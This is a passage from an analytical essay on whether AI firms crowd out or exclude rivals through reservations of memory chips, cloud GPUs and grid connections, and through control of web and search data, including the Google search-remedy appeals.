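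Meta may have kept its chips because it wanted to use them. Duffy (2026), in *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling shareholders in May that companies asked to buy compute almost every week. He said Meta had refused because it had a use for the machines, but would consider selling if it had built too many. If that is accurate, Anthropic would get access to compute once Meta had spare capacity, so this is crowding rather than exclusion under the test used for the shared cluster.

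The explanation would be less convincing if Meta left machines idle, or if it rented them to other companies but refused those with competing models. Bloomberg reported in July that Meta was building a cloud business, so its choice of customers may show whether it refuses competitors. For now Meta is not a bottleneck, since Anthropic has large contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. American law would be unlikely to help Anthropic anyway, because Meta would be refusing to sell something it had never chosen to sell, as in *Trinko*.

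These deals are much less reassuring for small developers. Anthropic could offer SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed only 120 GPUs for two months but could not find a suitable contract. Y Combinator later set up a cluster for the companies it backs. David Katz of Radical Ventures, another investment firm, texts the heads of cloud companies to ask what is available, and tells suppliers about start-ups that Radical is still considering. A founder without such a backer has to approach the same suppliers alone, and they increasingly ask for multi-year contracts and large deposits.

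## Does reserving chips, memory and power in advance keep others out?

A reservation is a contract or queue position that claims future capacity before anyone uses it. A start-up buys one when it signs for several years and pays a large deposit. Most reservations are ordinary business. A supplier takes less risk in building a factory if customers have promised to buy its output, and customers can plan around their deliveries. But a company that arrives after others have booked everything gets nothing, just as it would if someone had deliberately excluded it.

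Suppose lab A books 60 of the shared cluster's 100 daily hours for the whole of next year. If A fills them with work, the other labs are crowded into the remaining 40. If A uses only 30 and leaves the rest idle, it may be insuring itself against a busy month or trying to deprive B of compute. If A sublets its spare hours to C, D and E but refuses B, it is excluding B. To judge a real reservation, we need to know whether the capacity stands idle, whether its holder can resell it, whether new supply is coming, and whether there is evidence that the holder means to keep rivals out.

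### What OpenAI signed in Seoul

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the South Korean president and the heads of Samsung Electronics and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix. OpenAI (2025) then announced that the two chipmakers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DRAM is the working memory in almost every computer and phone, and HBM is a stacked form of it. Manufacturers make DRAM on silicon discs called wafers, which they cut into chips.

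The announcement gave no price or delivery dates and did not commit OpenAI to buying anything. DIGITIMES reported that the parties had signed a letter of intent, which is normally not binding.

News reports often put 900,000 wafers a month at 40% of world output. Tom's Hardware got that share by comparing the number with estimated world capacity in 2025, about 2.25 million wafers a month. An agency story carried by New Kerala gives 60%, which implies a capacity of 1.5 million. That is probably too low. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) puts Samsung at about 680,000 wafers a month and SK hynix at 620,000. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) gives the two firms 68% of DRAM revenue. If they had a similar share of wafers, world capacity was about 1.9 million a month.

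The date of the order matters more than these differences. A South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI was seeking to order the wafers in 2029, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025). The 40% therefore compares an order planned for 2029 with the factories of 2025.

| 900,000 wafers a month compared with | Capacity (wafers a month) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK hynix together, early 2026 | 1.3 million | 69% |
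| The world, estimated from revenue shares | 1.9 million | 47% |
| The world in 2025, usual estimate | 2.25 million | 40% |
| The world in 2029, if capacity grows 10% a year | 3.3 million | 27% |

No binding contract for this quantity has become public. In September 2026, TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* still described 900,000 as Samsung's estimate of what OpenAI's demand could eventually reach. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that Altman returned to Seoul that autumn, met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, but that neither company announced a supply deal.

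A much smaller supply plan did follow. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, in the second half of 2026. Samsung declined to comment.

Burch's figures allow a rough conversion of the reported supply into wafers. She estimates that the HBM on a board with two of Nvidia's B200 processors takes about 30% of a wafer. That board has roughly 384 gigabytes of HBM, or 3,072 gigabits, so one wafer yields about 10,000 gigabits. The reported supply would then need about 13,000 wafers a month for six months, or 1.4% of 900,000 a month. Even if HBM4 takes twice as much silicon, the share stays below 3%.

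### Why HBM leaves less ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factories, and HBM uses far more wafer area per bit. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a three-to-one ratio between HBM and DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers, and Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation. Vertical channels through the silicon connect the layers of an HBM stack and take up space on every chip, and a single faulty layer can ruin the whole stack.

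If a company has $W$ wafers and uses a share $h$ of them for HBM, its total output of memory is

$$B = W\left[(1-h) + \frac{h}{3}\right]$$

where one unit is the amount of ordinary memory that a wafer yields. With 100 wafers and no HBM, it makes 100 units. About 30% of SK hynix's DRAM capacity went to HBM in 2025, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce, and the share may approach 40% by 2027. At 30%, the 100 wafers yield 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM. At 40%, they yield 60 and about 13. Ordinary buyers lose ten units for every 3.3 that AI companies gain.

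Rising DDR5 prices should eventually pull some capacity back from HBM. In mid-2025 HBM sold for more than four times as much as DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). At four times the price and a third of the output, an HBM wafer earned a third more than a DDR5 wafer. If the price of DDR5 doubles and that of HBM stays the same, the HBM wafer earns a third less. TrendForce therefore expected DDR5 to become the more profitable product in early 2026 and thought suppliers might shift capacity towards it.

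Reservations slow that correction. By December 2025 Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026, so it could not simply drop HBM when DDR5 became more attractive. Much of the extra DDR5 also went into AI companies' servers rather than home computers.

Buyers can also adjust by using less memory in each processor. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* reports that Nvidia was considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its Rubin Ultra processor. Each processor would have a third less HBM, but the same supply of memory chips would be enough for 50% more processors.

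### What memory cost in 2026

TrendForce's estimates of contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, show how fast memory prices rose. The table's last figure is from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, published on 1 December 2026.

| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% (ordinary DRAM) |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% (ordinary DRAM, forecast) |
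| Q2 2026 | about +80% |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (ordinary DRAM, forecast) |

Compounding the first four rows gives a sevenfold price increase in a year, but average prices rose by less. The industry's DRAM revenue grew 4.7-fold, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later. If the volume sold grew by 20%, as Micron had forecast for 2026, the average price rose almost fourfold. Part of the difference is probably due to HBM, whose prices are steadier because they are set in annual contracts. Some of the rest is due to long-term agreements with price caps, which covered nearly half of purchases by late 2026. Buyers without such caps faced an increase closer to sevenfold.

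Clubic blames OpenAI's letters of intent for much of the rise in memory prices. It reports that a 32-gigabyte memory kit at one French retailer went from €139 to more than €340 within weeks because the market treated the letters as firm orders. The letters may well have alarmed other buyers into ordering early. But prices were already climbing in September 2025, when Micron raised its own by 30%, according to Burch. TrendForce attributes the jump that followed to cloud providers, which began buying memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI machines. The price data can't show how much of the increase came from the letters and how much from the cloud providers' orders.

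### Who had a contract and who did not

Fortune (2026) reports that by June Micron had signed 16 five-year "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take delivery. Each agreement sets a maximum and minimum price. Customers had backed the agreements with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* reports that the total of deposits and letters of credit had reached $32 billion by the end of September. That is about a fifth of the $150 billion in revenue Micron still expected under the agreements.

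These terms make hoarding expensive, because the customer pays for memory it leaves in a warehouse. Signing a letter of intent costs nothing, so the letter is a poor guide to how much memory the signer will take.

"Sold out" can also overstate how much customers have committed to buy. In October 2026 SK hynix called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) explains that the company was counting demand still under discussion. It had signed agreements with 14 customers, covering just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A newcomer could still have bargained for part of the remainder, though customers were already asking for twice as much HBM as SK hynix could supply.

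OpenAI's main competitors were among those making deals. In July, SK Group was pursuing memory agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic that Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals* values at $750 billion in total, while Samsung agreed to a five-year partnership with Broadcom. Nvidia's agreement was also a letter of intent, so the headline value warrants the same caution as the 900,000-wafer figure. Still, OpenAI clearly had not shut these companies out of the market.

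Smaller and less profitable customers did worse, although having a contract mattered more than being an AI company. Nine of Micron's 16 customers were car-industry suppliers, and Micron (2026) names the parts makers DENSO and Hyundai Mobis among its partners. PC makers and memory module assemblers had agreed quantities with the manufacturers for 2026 and received them each quarter, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. They may get less in 2027 as factories switch to server memory. Phone makers' allocations stayed tight, and they were making fewer phones.

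Consumers had no memory reserved for them. Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to serve "larger, strategic customers", and Valve's Steam Deck games console sold out worldwide. Some buyers turned to small Taiwanese manufacturers that still make older types of memory. The largest, Nanya, increased its quarterly revenue from under $1 billion in late 2025 to almost $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Nanya's sales were still only about 2% of the world market, too little to replace the supply that the three big makers had diverted.

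### Was the shortage deliberate?

Burch suggests that OpenAI might buy more memory than it needs to keep devices that can run AI models scarce and expensive. AI companies charge people to use models in data centres, and someone with enough memory in a laptop could run a free model instead. Her hypothesis rests on her estimate that OpenAI's planned data centres need less than 30% of the 10.8 million wafers that 900,000 a month would supply in a year.

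Burch understates the surplus because of an arithmetic error. She assumes 3 million boards that each use half a wafer of memory, which comes to 1.5 million wafers, or 14% of the total, not the 3 million she gives. But the surplus is hypothetical, because she treats the letters as purchases. She also compares the needs of one set of data centres with a supply that OpenAI might want year after year, as it expands and replaces old machines.

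The strategy would also be a poor bargain for OpenAI, because it would pay for the idle memory while Google and Anthropic would benefit just as much if fewer people ran models at home. The same problem discourages any one of several incumbents from buying up an input to keep a newcomer out. A shortage would raise OpenAI's own costs too.

Critics can cite a remark Altman made on a podcast in autumn 2026, when he called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers. The remark shows that he would like data centres to have more of it, not that he wants memory to sit unused, though either could make laptops more expensive.

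The clearest case of idle capacity involves Korean manufacturers, not AI companies. They used to sell their old machines to cheaper producers, who kept using them. According to Burch, the manufacturers began storing working machines instead because they feared American retaliation if the machines reached companies with ties to China.

New factories are coming, but slowly. Micron expects the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, and they will affect the market only some quarters later. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The contracts probably encourage construction, since guaranteed sales make it safer to build in an industry known for gluts.

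Customers can also reserve new output in advance. SK hynix plans to keep a similar share of its capacity under long-term contracts, and Korean media report that some Chinese technology companies want agreements lasting until 2035. In the related market for data-centre storage drives, TrendForce finds that buyers have already claimed most of the added supply and little reaches the open market. Added supply that is already reserved helps latecomers less than added hours did on the shared cluster, where they went to whoever was waiting.

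### Paying for three years to use two months

Early in the AI boom, small companies could rent chips from a large cloud provider without a long commitment. Deposits on today's multi-year contracts are often as high as 30% of the price, according to Hindustan Times, and some providers also want a guarantor who will pay if a start-up can't.

The start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months would pay about $530,000, assuming a price of $3 an hour for each GPU. A three-year contract for the same machines would cost $9.5 million, with $2.8 million due at the start, more than five times the price of the two-month job. Providers have sound reasons for these terms, since they buy expensive hardware before the rent comes in and young companies often fail. But the terms select customers by their credit, so they can exclude a start-up that has an excellent use for the chips but little credit.

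A shortage also encourages those who can pay to book too much. Suppose a reserved hour costs $c$, an hour the company turns out not to need resells for $s$, and each hour it lacks costs it $v$. Reserving another hour pays if the chance of needing it is at least

$$p^* = \frac{c-s}{v-s}$$

Suppose a reserved hour costs $3 and resells for $1. If the company can rent a missing hour later for $4, $p^*$ is two-thirds, and it books only the hours it will probably need. If nobody will have hours to sell later and each missing hour would cost the company $9 in lost business, $p^*$ falls to a quarter, and it also books hours it probably won't use. Every company that does this leaves fewer hours for the others, which gives them a reason to do the same.

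Hindustan Times reports that some companies are contracting for more than they need, as a hedge. British researchers hold idle processors on shared machines for the same reason. Companies risk buying too much as well as too little. The head of Instinct, an AI assistant start-up that had just raised $1 billion, has said he struggled to decide whether to buy compute for 100 million users who may never come.

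Resale makes over-booking more attractive but less harmful. If the resale price in the example rises from $1 to $2.50, $p^*$ drops to about 8%, so the company books more, but the hours it doesn't need now go to someone else. Some start-ups have resold capacity after their products attracted fewer users than they expected. Intermediaries such as San Francisco Compute find data centres with spare chips and rent those chips to AI companies.

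Price rises can turn a reservation into an investment. After the 60% rise in H100 rents, a company that signed a long contract at $3 could now sublet at $4.80, if its contract allows it. The rise is unusual because Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and older chips normally get cheaper. A company that sublets for profit benefits from scarcity, but it has every reason to sell to the highest bidder, including a competitor, whereas a firm trying to keep rivals out would refuse their money.

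Some reservations fail because the promised capacity arrives late or not in full. Arcee, which develops open models, had secured money and compute from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre ran late. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says suppliers have cancelled announced projects or built much less than they promised. So the total of announced reservations overstates how much capacity their holders control today.

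The published accounts contain no case of a company reserving cloud chips to keep them from a rival. They do show investors such as Y Combinator booking clusters for the companies they back. This arrangement excludes outsiders, much as Törbel's villagers did, because members in both cases needed a supply they could count on.

### Waiting for a grid connection

A large data centre may use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, so its owner must apply to the local utility or grid operator for a certain amount of power at a certain site. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load, what upgrades it would require and who should pay for them. If the owner accepts the terms, the two sides sign an agreement and construction begins, which can take years.

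Traditionally, operators studied applications in order of arrival, assuming each time that everyone ahead in the queue would complete their projects. If one applicant dropped out, the operator might have to repeat the later studies, and the remaining applicants could have to pay for an upgrade whose cost the dropout was going to share.

A place near the front of the queue was therefore valuable, and it used to be cheap. A developer who wanted one data centre could apply in five locations and keep whichever got power first, which made one data centre look like five to the grid operator.

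Few requests to connect to the grid in the United States turn into working projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 14% of the power-plant capacity for which developers requested connection between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. At that point almost 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage was waiting, about twice the combined capacity of all existing American power plants. Data centres and other large users usually apply through a separate process, where requests have grown even faster. In Texas their requests reached about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024. The most power the Texas grid had ever delivered at one moment was about 85.5 gigawatts.

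Deposits discourage the weakest applications. If a project has a probability $p$ of going ahead, a connection would be worth $V$ to it, the application fee is $F$, and the developer forfeits a deposit $D$ by withdrawing, applying is worthwhile when

$$pV > F + (1-p)D$$

Suppose a connection is worth $20 million and the application fee is $100,000. Without a deposit, even a project with a 5% chance of going ahead should apply, because its expected gain is $1 million. A $5 million deposit, lost if the project doesn't go ahead, raises its expected cost to $4.85 million, so applying is no longer worthwhile. A project with a 60% chance should still apply, because its expected gain is $12 million and its expected cost is $2.1 million.

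Ohio has tried something similar. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved a rule for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. They must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests soon fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Many of the dropped requests were presumably duplicates or for projects unlikely to be built, but some may have come from serious projects whose backers couldn't afford the commitment. We can't tell from the totals how many there were of each.

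Other reforms test whether a project is ready. A 2023 order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made American grid operators study power plants in batches, demand proof that developers control the land, and penalize many developers who withdraw late. A 2025 Texas law makes large electricity users pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose any duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. Britain's system operator went further in 2025 and reordered a queue of more than 700 gigawatts, so projects that aren't ready can lose their places to others behind them.

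A rule for taking back unused places matters most for exclusion, because it limits how long anyone can hold capacity without building. Its deadlines need to be set carefully, because a data centre may miss its date when a transformer or chip shipment arrives late, and may take several years to fill even if everything goes well. An operator that takes back power too soon could leave a half-finished building without electricity.

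A place in the queue for a grid connection normally belongs to a site, so a company can often sell it only by selling the land or the project, which is slower than reselling chips. The grid has spare capacity most of the time because engineers size it for the few hours of highest demand. Some operators let a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to cut its use in those hours, so a latecomer can connect without taking anyone else's place.

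An article on Mondaq warns that large technology companies control data centres, along with their energy supply and grid connections, and could restrict smaller firms' access or attach conditions to it, which might count as an abuse of dominance under EU law. The article identifies no company that has done so. Speculative and precautionary applications can explain the long queues for grid connections even if no company is trying to keep competitors out. Utilities often keep applicants' names confidential, so it is hard to check whether any company is.

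### What would reveal an attempt to exclude

For memory, chips and power, the public record provides much stronger evidence of crowding, made worse by buyers reserving supply as a precaution, than of deliberate exclusion. Other records could change that judgement.

| Resource | Would point to exclusion | Would point to ordinary need |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stockpiles that keep growing with no processors to use them, or contracts that bar the maker from supplying certain rivals | Deliveries that match the number of processors the buyer installs |
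| Cloud chips | Reserved chips that stay idle while their holder refuses good offers from competitors | Surplus chips that the holder offers to anyone at the market price |
| Grid connections | One company holding power at several sites where it isn't building | Construction on schedule, and power use rising towards the reserved amount |

Suppliers already have most of this information. Memory makers know what they delivered to whom, cloud providers log how heavily customers use their machines, and utilities meter every connection. A competition authority could demand these records, along with a company's internal messages explaining why it was reserving so much.

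## Can data be made scarce when copying it uses none up?

Any number of developers can train on copies of the same dataset, so there is no overuse to prevent. In the fishing example, sending five boats away let the other five catch more, but keeping a developer away from a news archive leaves no extra articles for anyone else. Excluding developers from data therefore needs a justification other than preventing overuse.

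Whoever holds the data can still profit from keeping it scarce. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, explain that control over personal data can reinforce itself, because a service with more users collects more data, improves faster and attracts still more users.

People who close their data usually cite the load on their servers, privacy or the need to pay creators. The first reason applies to crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Copying a page doesn't use it up, but the server that delivers it has limited capacity. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), requests from OpenAI's crawler GPTBot grew 147% in the year to July 2025, and those from one of Meta's crawlers grew 843%. Server load is a good reason to slow crawlers down, but a weaker one for refusing them altogether. Developers could also share a single download, such as the free web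 archive that the non-profit Common Crawl publishes.

Privacy can justify refusing to share data at all, since nobody can reliably take back a leaked medical record. If the holder can remove the sensitive details, it can share the rest. The argument about paying creators is harder to settle and depends partly on how holders restrict access.

### How holders keep data to themselves

The most common method is a text file called robots.txt, in which a site lists the crawlers it doesn't want and the pages they should leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, reports that in August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared identities and switching between networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler.

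European law gives the file more force. EU copyright law lets developers mine content they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable way (Lawenda 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs.

A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler it recognizes. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, which relays traffic between them and their visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* says Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025, while Lawenda says it asks the owners of new sites whether to block them. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested such network-level blocks and found that they protect sites better than robots.txt does, though few sites used them at the time.

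Terms of service that forbid copying are written in ordinary prose, and to enforce them a site's owner has to discover a breach and go to court. In a 2024 audit, summarized in *terms.txt*, Longpre and colleagues found that such terms restricted 45% of C4, a large training dataset, and often contradicted the same sites' robots.txt files.

Licensing lets data owners choose who gets access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that some sites, particularly news outlets, blocked the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner had a licensing agreement. That access may not be exclusive, since such a site might admit any other developer that paid. A licence can also exclude smaller developers if only the largest can afford it.

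Some data never reaches the web. A search engine, for example, records what people type and which results they click, and no crawler can download those records.

### How much of the web has closed

In April 2023 almost no sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. Counts since then vary widely, mainly because researchers looked at different parts of the web. The table includes a count by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools and so has an interest in the subject.

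| Date | What was counted | Share closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Top news sites in ten countries that blocked OpenAI's crawlers | 48% | Fletcher, cited by Lawenda |
| April 2024 | Text in three training datasets under robots.txt restrictions | Over 5% | Longpre and colleagues, cited by *terms.txt* |
| Aug–Sept 2025 | Top million sites that fully blocked GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
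| 2026 | 11,100 popular landing pages whose sites named an AI crawler in a block | 12.7% | Zyte |
| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries with any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) | Lawenda |

Most websites are still open, but popular ones are much more likely to have closed. Lawenda found that sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites among the world's top 10,000, 31.3% had opted out. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, restrictions covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

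Blocking also varies with the quality of the site. Lawenda reports that *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The study also found that misinformation sites rely relatively more on technical blocks, so robots.txt files alone somewhat overstate how open those sites are.

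Often the site's owner didn't decide whether to opt out of AI training. In the late summer of 2026, Shoptet, a platform for online shops, began opting its customers' sites out by default. That default produced 78% of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list. Where owners had to switch an opt-out on themselves, at most 2.1% did. The number of opt-outs therefore doesn't show how many owners object to developers training on their pages.

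Lawenda's lists also miss some closed sites because they come from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list.

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards body for the news industry, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checked block Common Crawl's crawler, the highest figure it gives for any AI-related crawler. This probably hurts newcomers most, because start-ups that rely on the free archive get only what is left, while large developers have their own crawlers, can buy licences and keep whatever they copied before sites blocked them.

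### One crawler for search and AI

A publisher can block GPTBot and still appear in Google's search results, but Google's main crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for both search and AI answers. *terms.txt* reports that mixed-use crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler requests. Blocking one of them to prevent AI training can also remove a site from search results.

A site can use a separate label, Google-Extended, to refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on the site's pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 8.9% of the top million sites used it. But the label doesn't cover AI Overviews, the written answers Google puts above its search results. In 2025 a site could stay out of them only by limiting the excerpts Google showed in ordinary results, or by leaving Google Search.

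The share of pages that block Googlebot, Google's search crawler, stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, while the share that block OpenAI's GPTBot rose. As a result, Google can read pages for its AI answers that OpenAI and Anthropic can't, unless those companies pay or ignore the sites' instructions.

Google gained this advantage without shutting anyone out, because publishers themselves block other crawlers and admit Google's in return for the readers it sends them. In mid-2025, according to Cloudflare figures in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent back, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. A publisher that admits only Google is making a sensible trade, but the trade becomes less fair when Google uses its position in search to obtain pages for a product that may keep readers from visiting the publisher's site.

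Courts and regulators have responded differently. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the American search case, Mehta (2025) refused to make Google give publishers more choice over how it uses their content, because the request was unrelated to Google's illegal conduct. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving search.

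A separate permission of this kind would give publishers more bargaining power with Google. It wouldn't by itself give other developers access, and if many publishers withheld it, Google would lose pages that its competitors already lack.

### The searches that only Google sees

The American case was about data generated inside a product. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The contracts covered the access points for about half of American searches.

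The records of those searches are non-rival, but a person who types a question into Google usually doesn't also type it into Bing, so only Google learns which result that person chose. Google uses such data at every stage, from deciding what to crawl to ranking the results. By directing searches to itself, Google kept rivals from collecting the data they needed to improve. Mehta credited Google's engineers with building the best search engine and did not attribute its success to the contracts alone.

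The remedy covers both the contracts and the data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, lets Google keep paying to be the default but limits agreements that require default placement to one year. Google can't make a phone maker take Search or Gemini to get its app store, or stop a partner from offering a competing search engine or AI product. Mehta rejected the government's requests to force a sale of the Chrome browser and to ban payments.

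For six years, Google must also share some of what it has with "qualified competitors".

| What Google must supply | Price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the web addresses in its index, with the dates it first saw and last crawled each, and a spam score | Marginal cost | The list doesn't include the pages' text |
| User data behind two of its search models, GLUE and RankEmbed | Marginal cost | At least two releases, after privacy safeguards are in place; no algorithms or ranking signals |
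| Live search results | No worse than other customers' terms | Five-year licence; at most 40% of a competitor's US searches in the first year, then less |
| Text ads beside search results | No worse than other customers' terms | Five-year licence |

Marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more copy, is a reasonable price for existing data because a competitor's copy takes nothing from Google's. But that price doesn't help cover the cost of collecting the data, so it would be a poor general rule for firms that collected theirs lawfully. Here the court was also trying to deprive Google of what it had gained by breaking the law.

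To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete either in search or against it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains why it must also requalify every year. Google warned that a company might qualify, take the data and then give up competing. The government called yearly checks red tape, but the court thought an audit after the fact would come too late. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a committee of technical experts.

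AI companies can also qualify for the data. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolized. The court answered that people use chatbots to look things up, much as they use search engines, and that Google must not repeat its methods with chatbots. The opinion names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would easily requalify. Recipients may use the data only for search, search advertising or AI products of this kind, and can't resell it.

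In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) doubts that shorter contracts will achieve much, because no other company can outbid Google for the default. Sharma is more hopeful about the shared data, provided it is recent, cheap and usable alongside a competitor's own technology. Even then, a competitor that receives a list of addresses has to download the pages, and many sites that allow Googlebot may block the competitor's crawler.

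Google says in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing data would endanger Americans' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The falling cap on search results answers much of the second objection. The privacy objection is harder to answer because unusual searches are the most likely to identify someone and are also the ones a small search engine sees least often. Strong safeguards may therefore remove some of the most useful data.

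### Where the appeals stand

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the sharing. It argued that if it handed over its trade secrets and then won the appeal, it couldn't get them back, The Business Times reported. It did not ask to pause the one-year limit on contracts. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

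In May Mehta refused the pause for the time being because any sharing was still months away. The government thought then that it might begin in the autumn or winter. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask for a pause again.

The states want the appeals court to ban payments for default placement. They argue in a filing that Google can otherwise use its past gains to "buy tomorrow's defaults" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google filed its last brief on 19 October, again arguing that the case punishes success it had earned (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

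### If nobody pays for new pages

Search data accumulates as a by-product of running a search engine, but somebody has to write the pages it searches. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models what happens when AI answers replace visits to those pages. It treats the crawlable web as a common-pool resource like a fishery, except that an AI search engine removes nothing from the stock. The engine can instead cut off the income that pays for new pages.

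Suppose the engine keeps a share $e$ of a page's value and returns the rest to the publisher as visits. A publisher of quality $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1, earns $r(1-e)\theta$ if it stays open to the crawler. If it closes, it earns $\omega\theta - \kappa$ from subscriptions and licences, where $\kappa$ is the fixed cost of closing. The best publishers leave first, because they have the most to gain from subscribers and pay the same fixed cost. The volume of usable content, $N$, then changes at the rate

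$$\dot N = n(e)\,N\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - \lambda(e)\,N$$

where $K$ is the most the web can hold. Renewal, $n(e)$, depends on the income of the publishers that remain open, so it falls as the engine keeps more. The rate at which content goes out of date, $\lambda(e)$, rises because publishers switch to live news and other material that an engine can't reuse for long.

The table applies the model to invented numbers: $r=10$, $\omega=6$, $\kappa=2$, evenly spread quality, renewal that starts at 1 a year, and decay that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as $e$ goes from 0 to 1.

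| Share of value the engine keeps | Publishers still open | Long-run volume, as % of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All | 90 |
| 60% | All | 60 |
| 65% | All but the best fifth | 26 |
| 70% | All but the best third | 0 |

The decline is slow at first, then very steep once good publishers start to leave. An engine run for the long term would stop extracting before the collapse. With several engines, each gains from its own extraction but bears only part of the damage, so under Peyronnet's assumptions they tend to extract more in total than a single engine would.

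The model makes the danger look more certain than it is. It assumes that new pages depend entirely on income from search visits, so it leaves out people who write for free and institutions that publish with public money. Collapse in the model also means only that pages disappear from the open web, and some would survive behind paywalls. There is some evidence for the first step, the loss of visits. Peyronnet cites an estimate that AI Overviews cut daily visits to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Another study he cites found that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers got less traffic than they would have otherwise, so publishers can't easily avoid the loss by blocking.

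### Does payment require exclusivity?

In Peyronnet's model, publishers need to get back a large enough share of the value, which could come from fees just as well as from visits. A publisher's survival doesn't depend on whether one developer pays the fee or ten do, but an exclusive licence may pay better.

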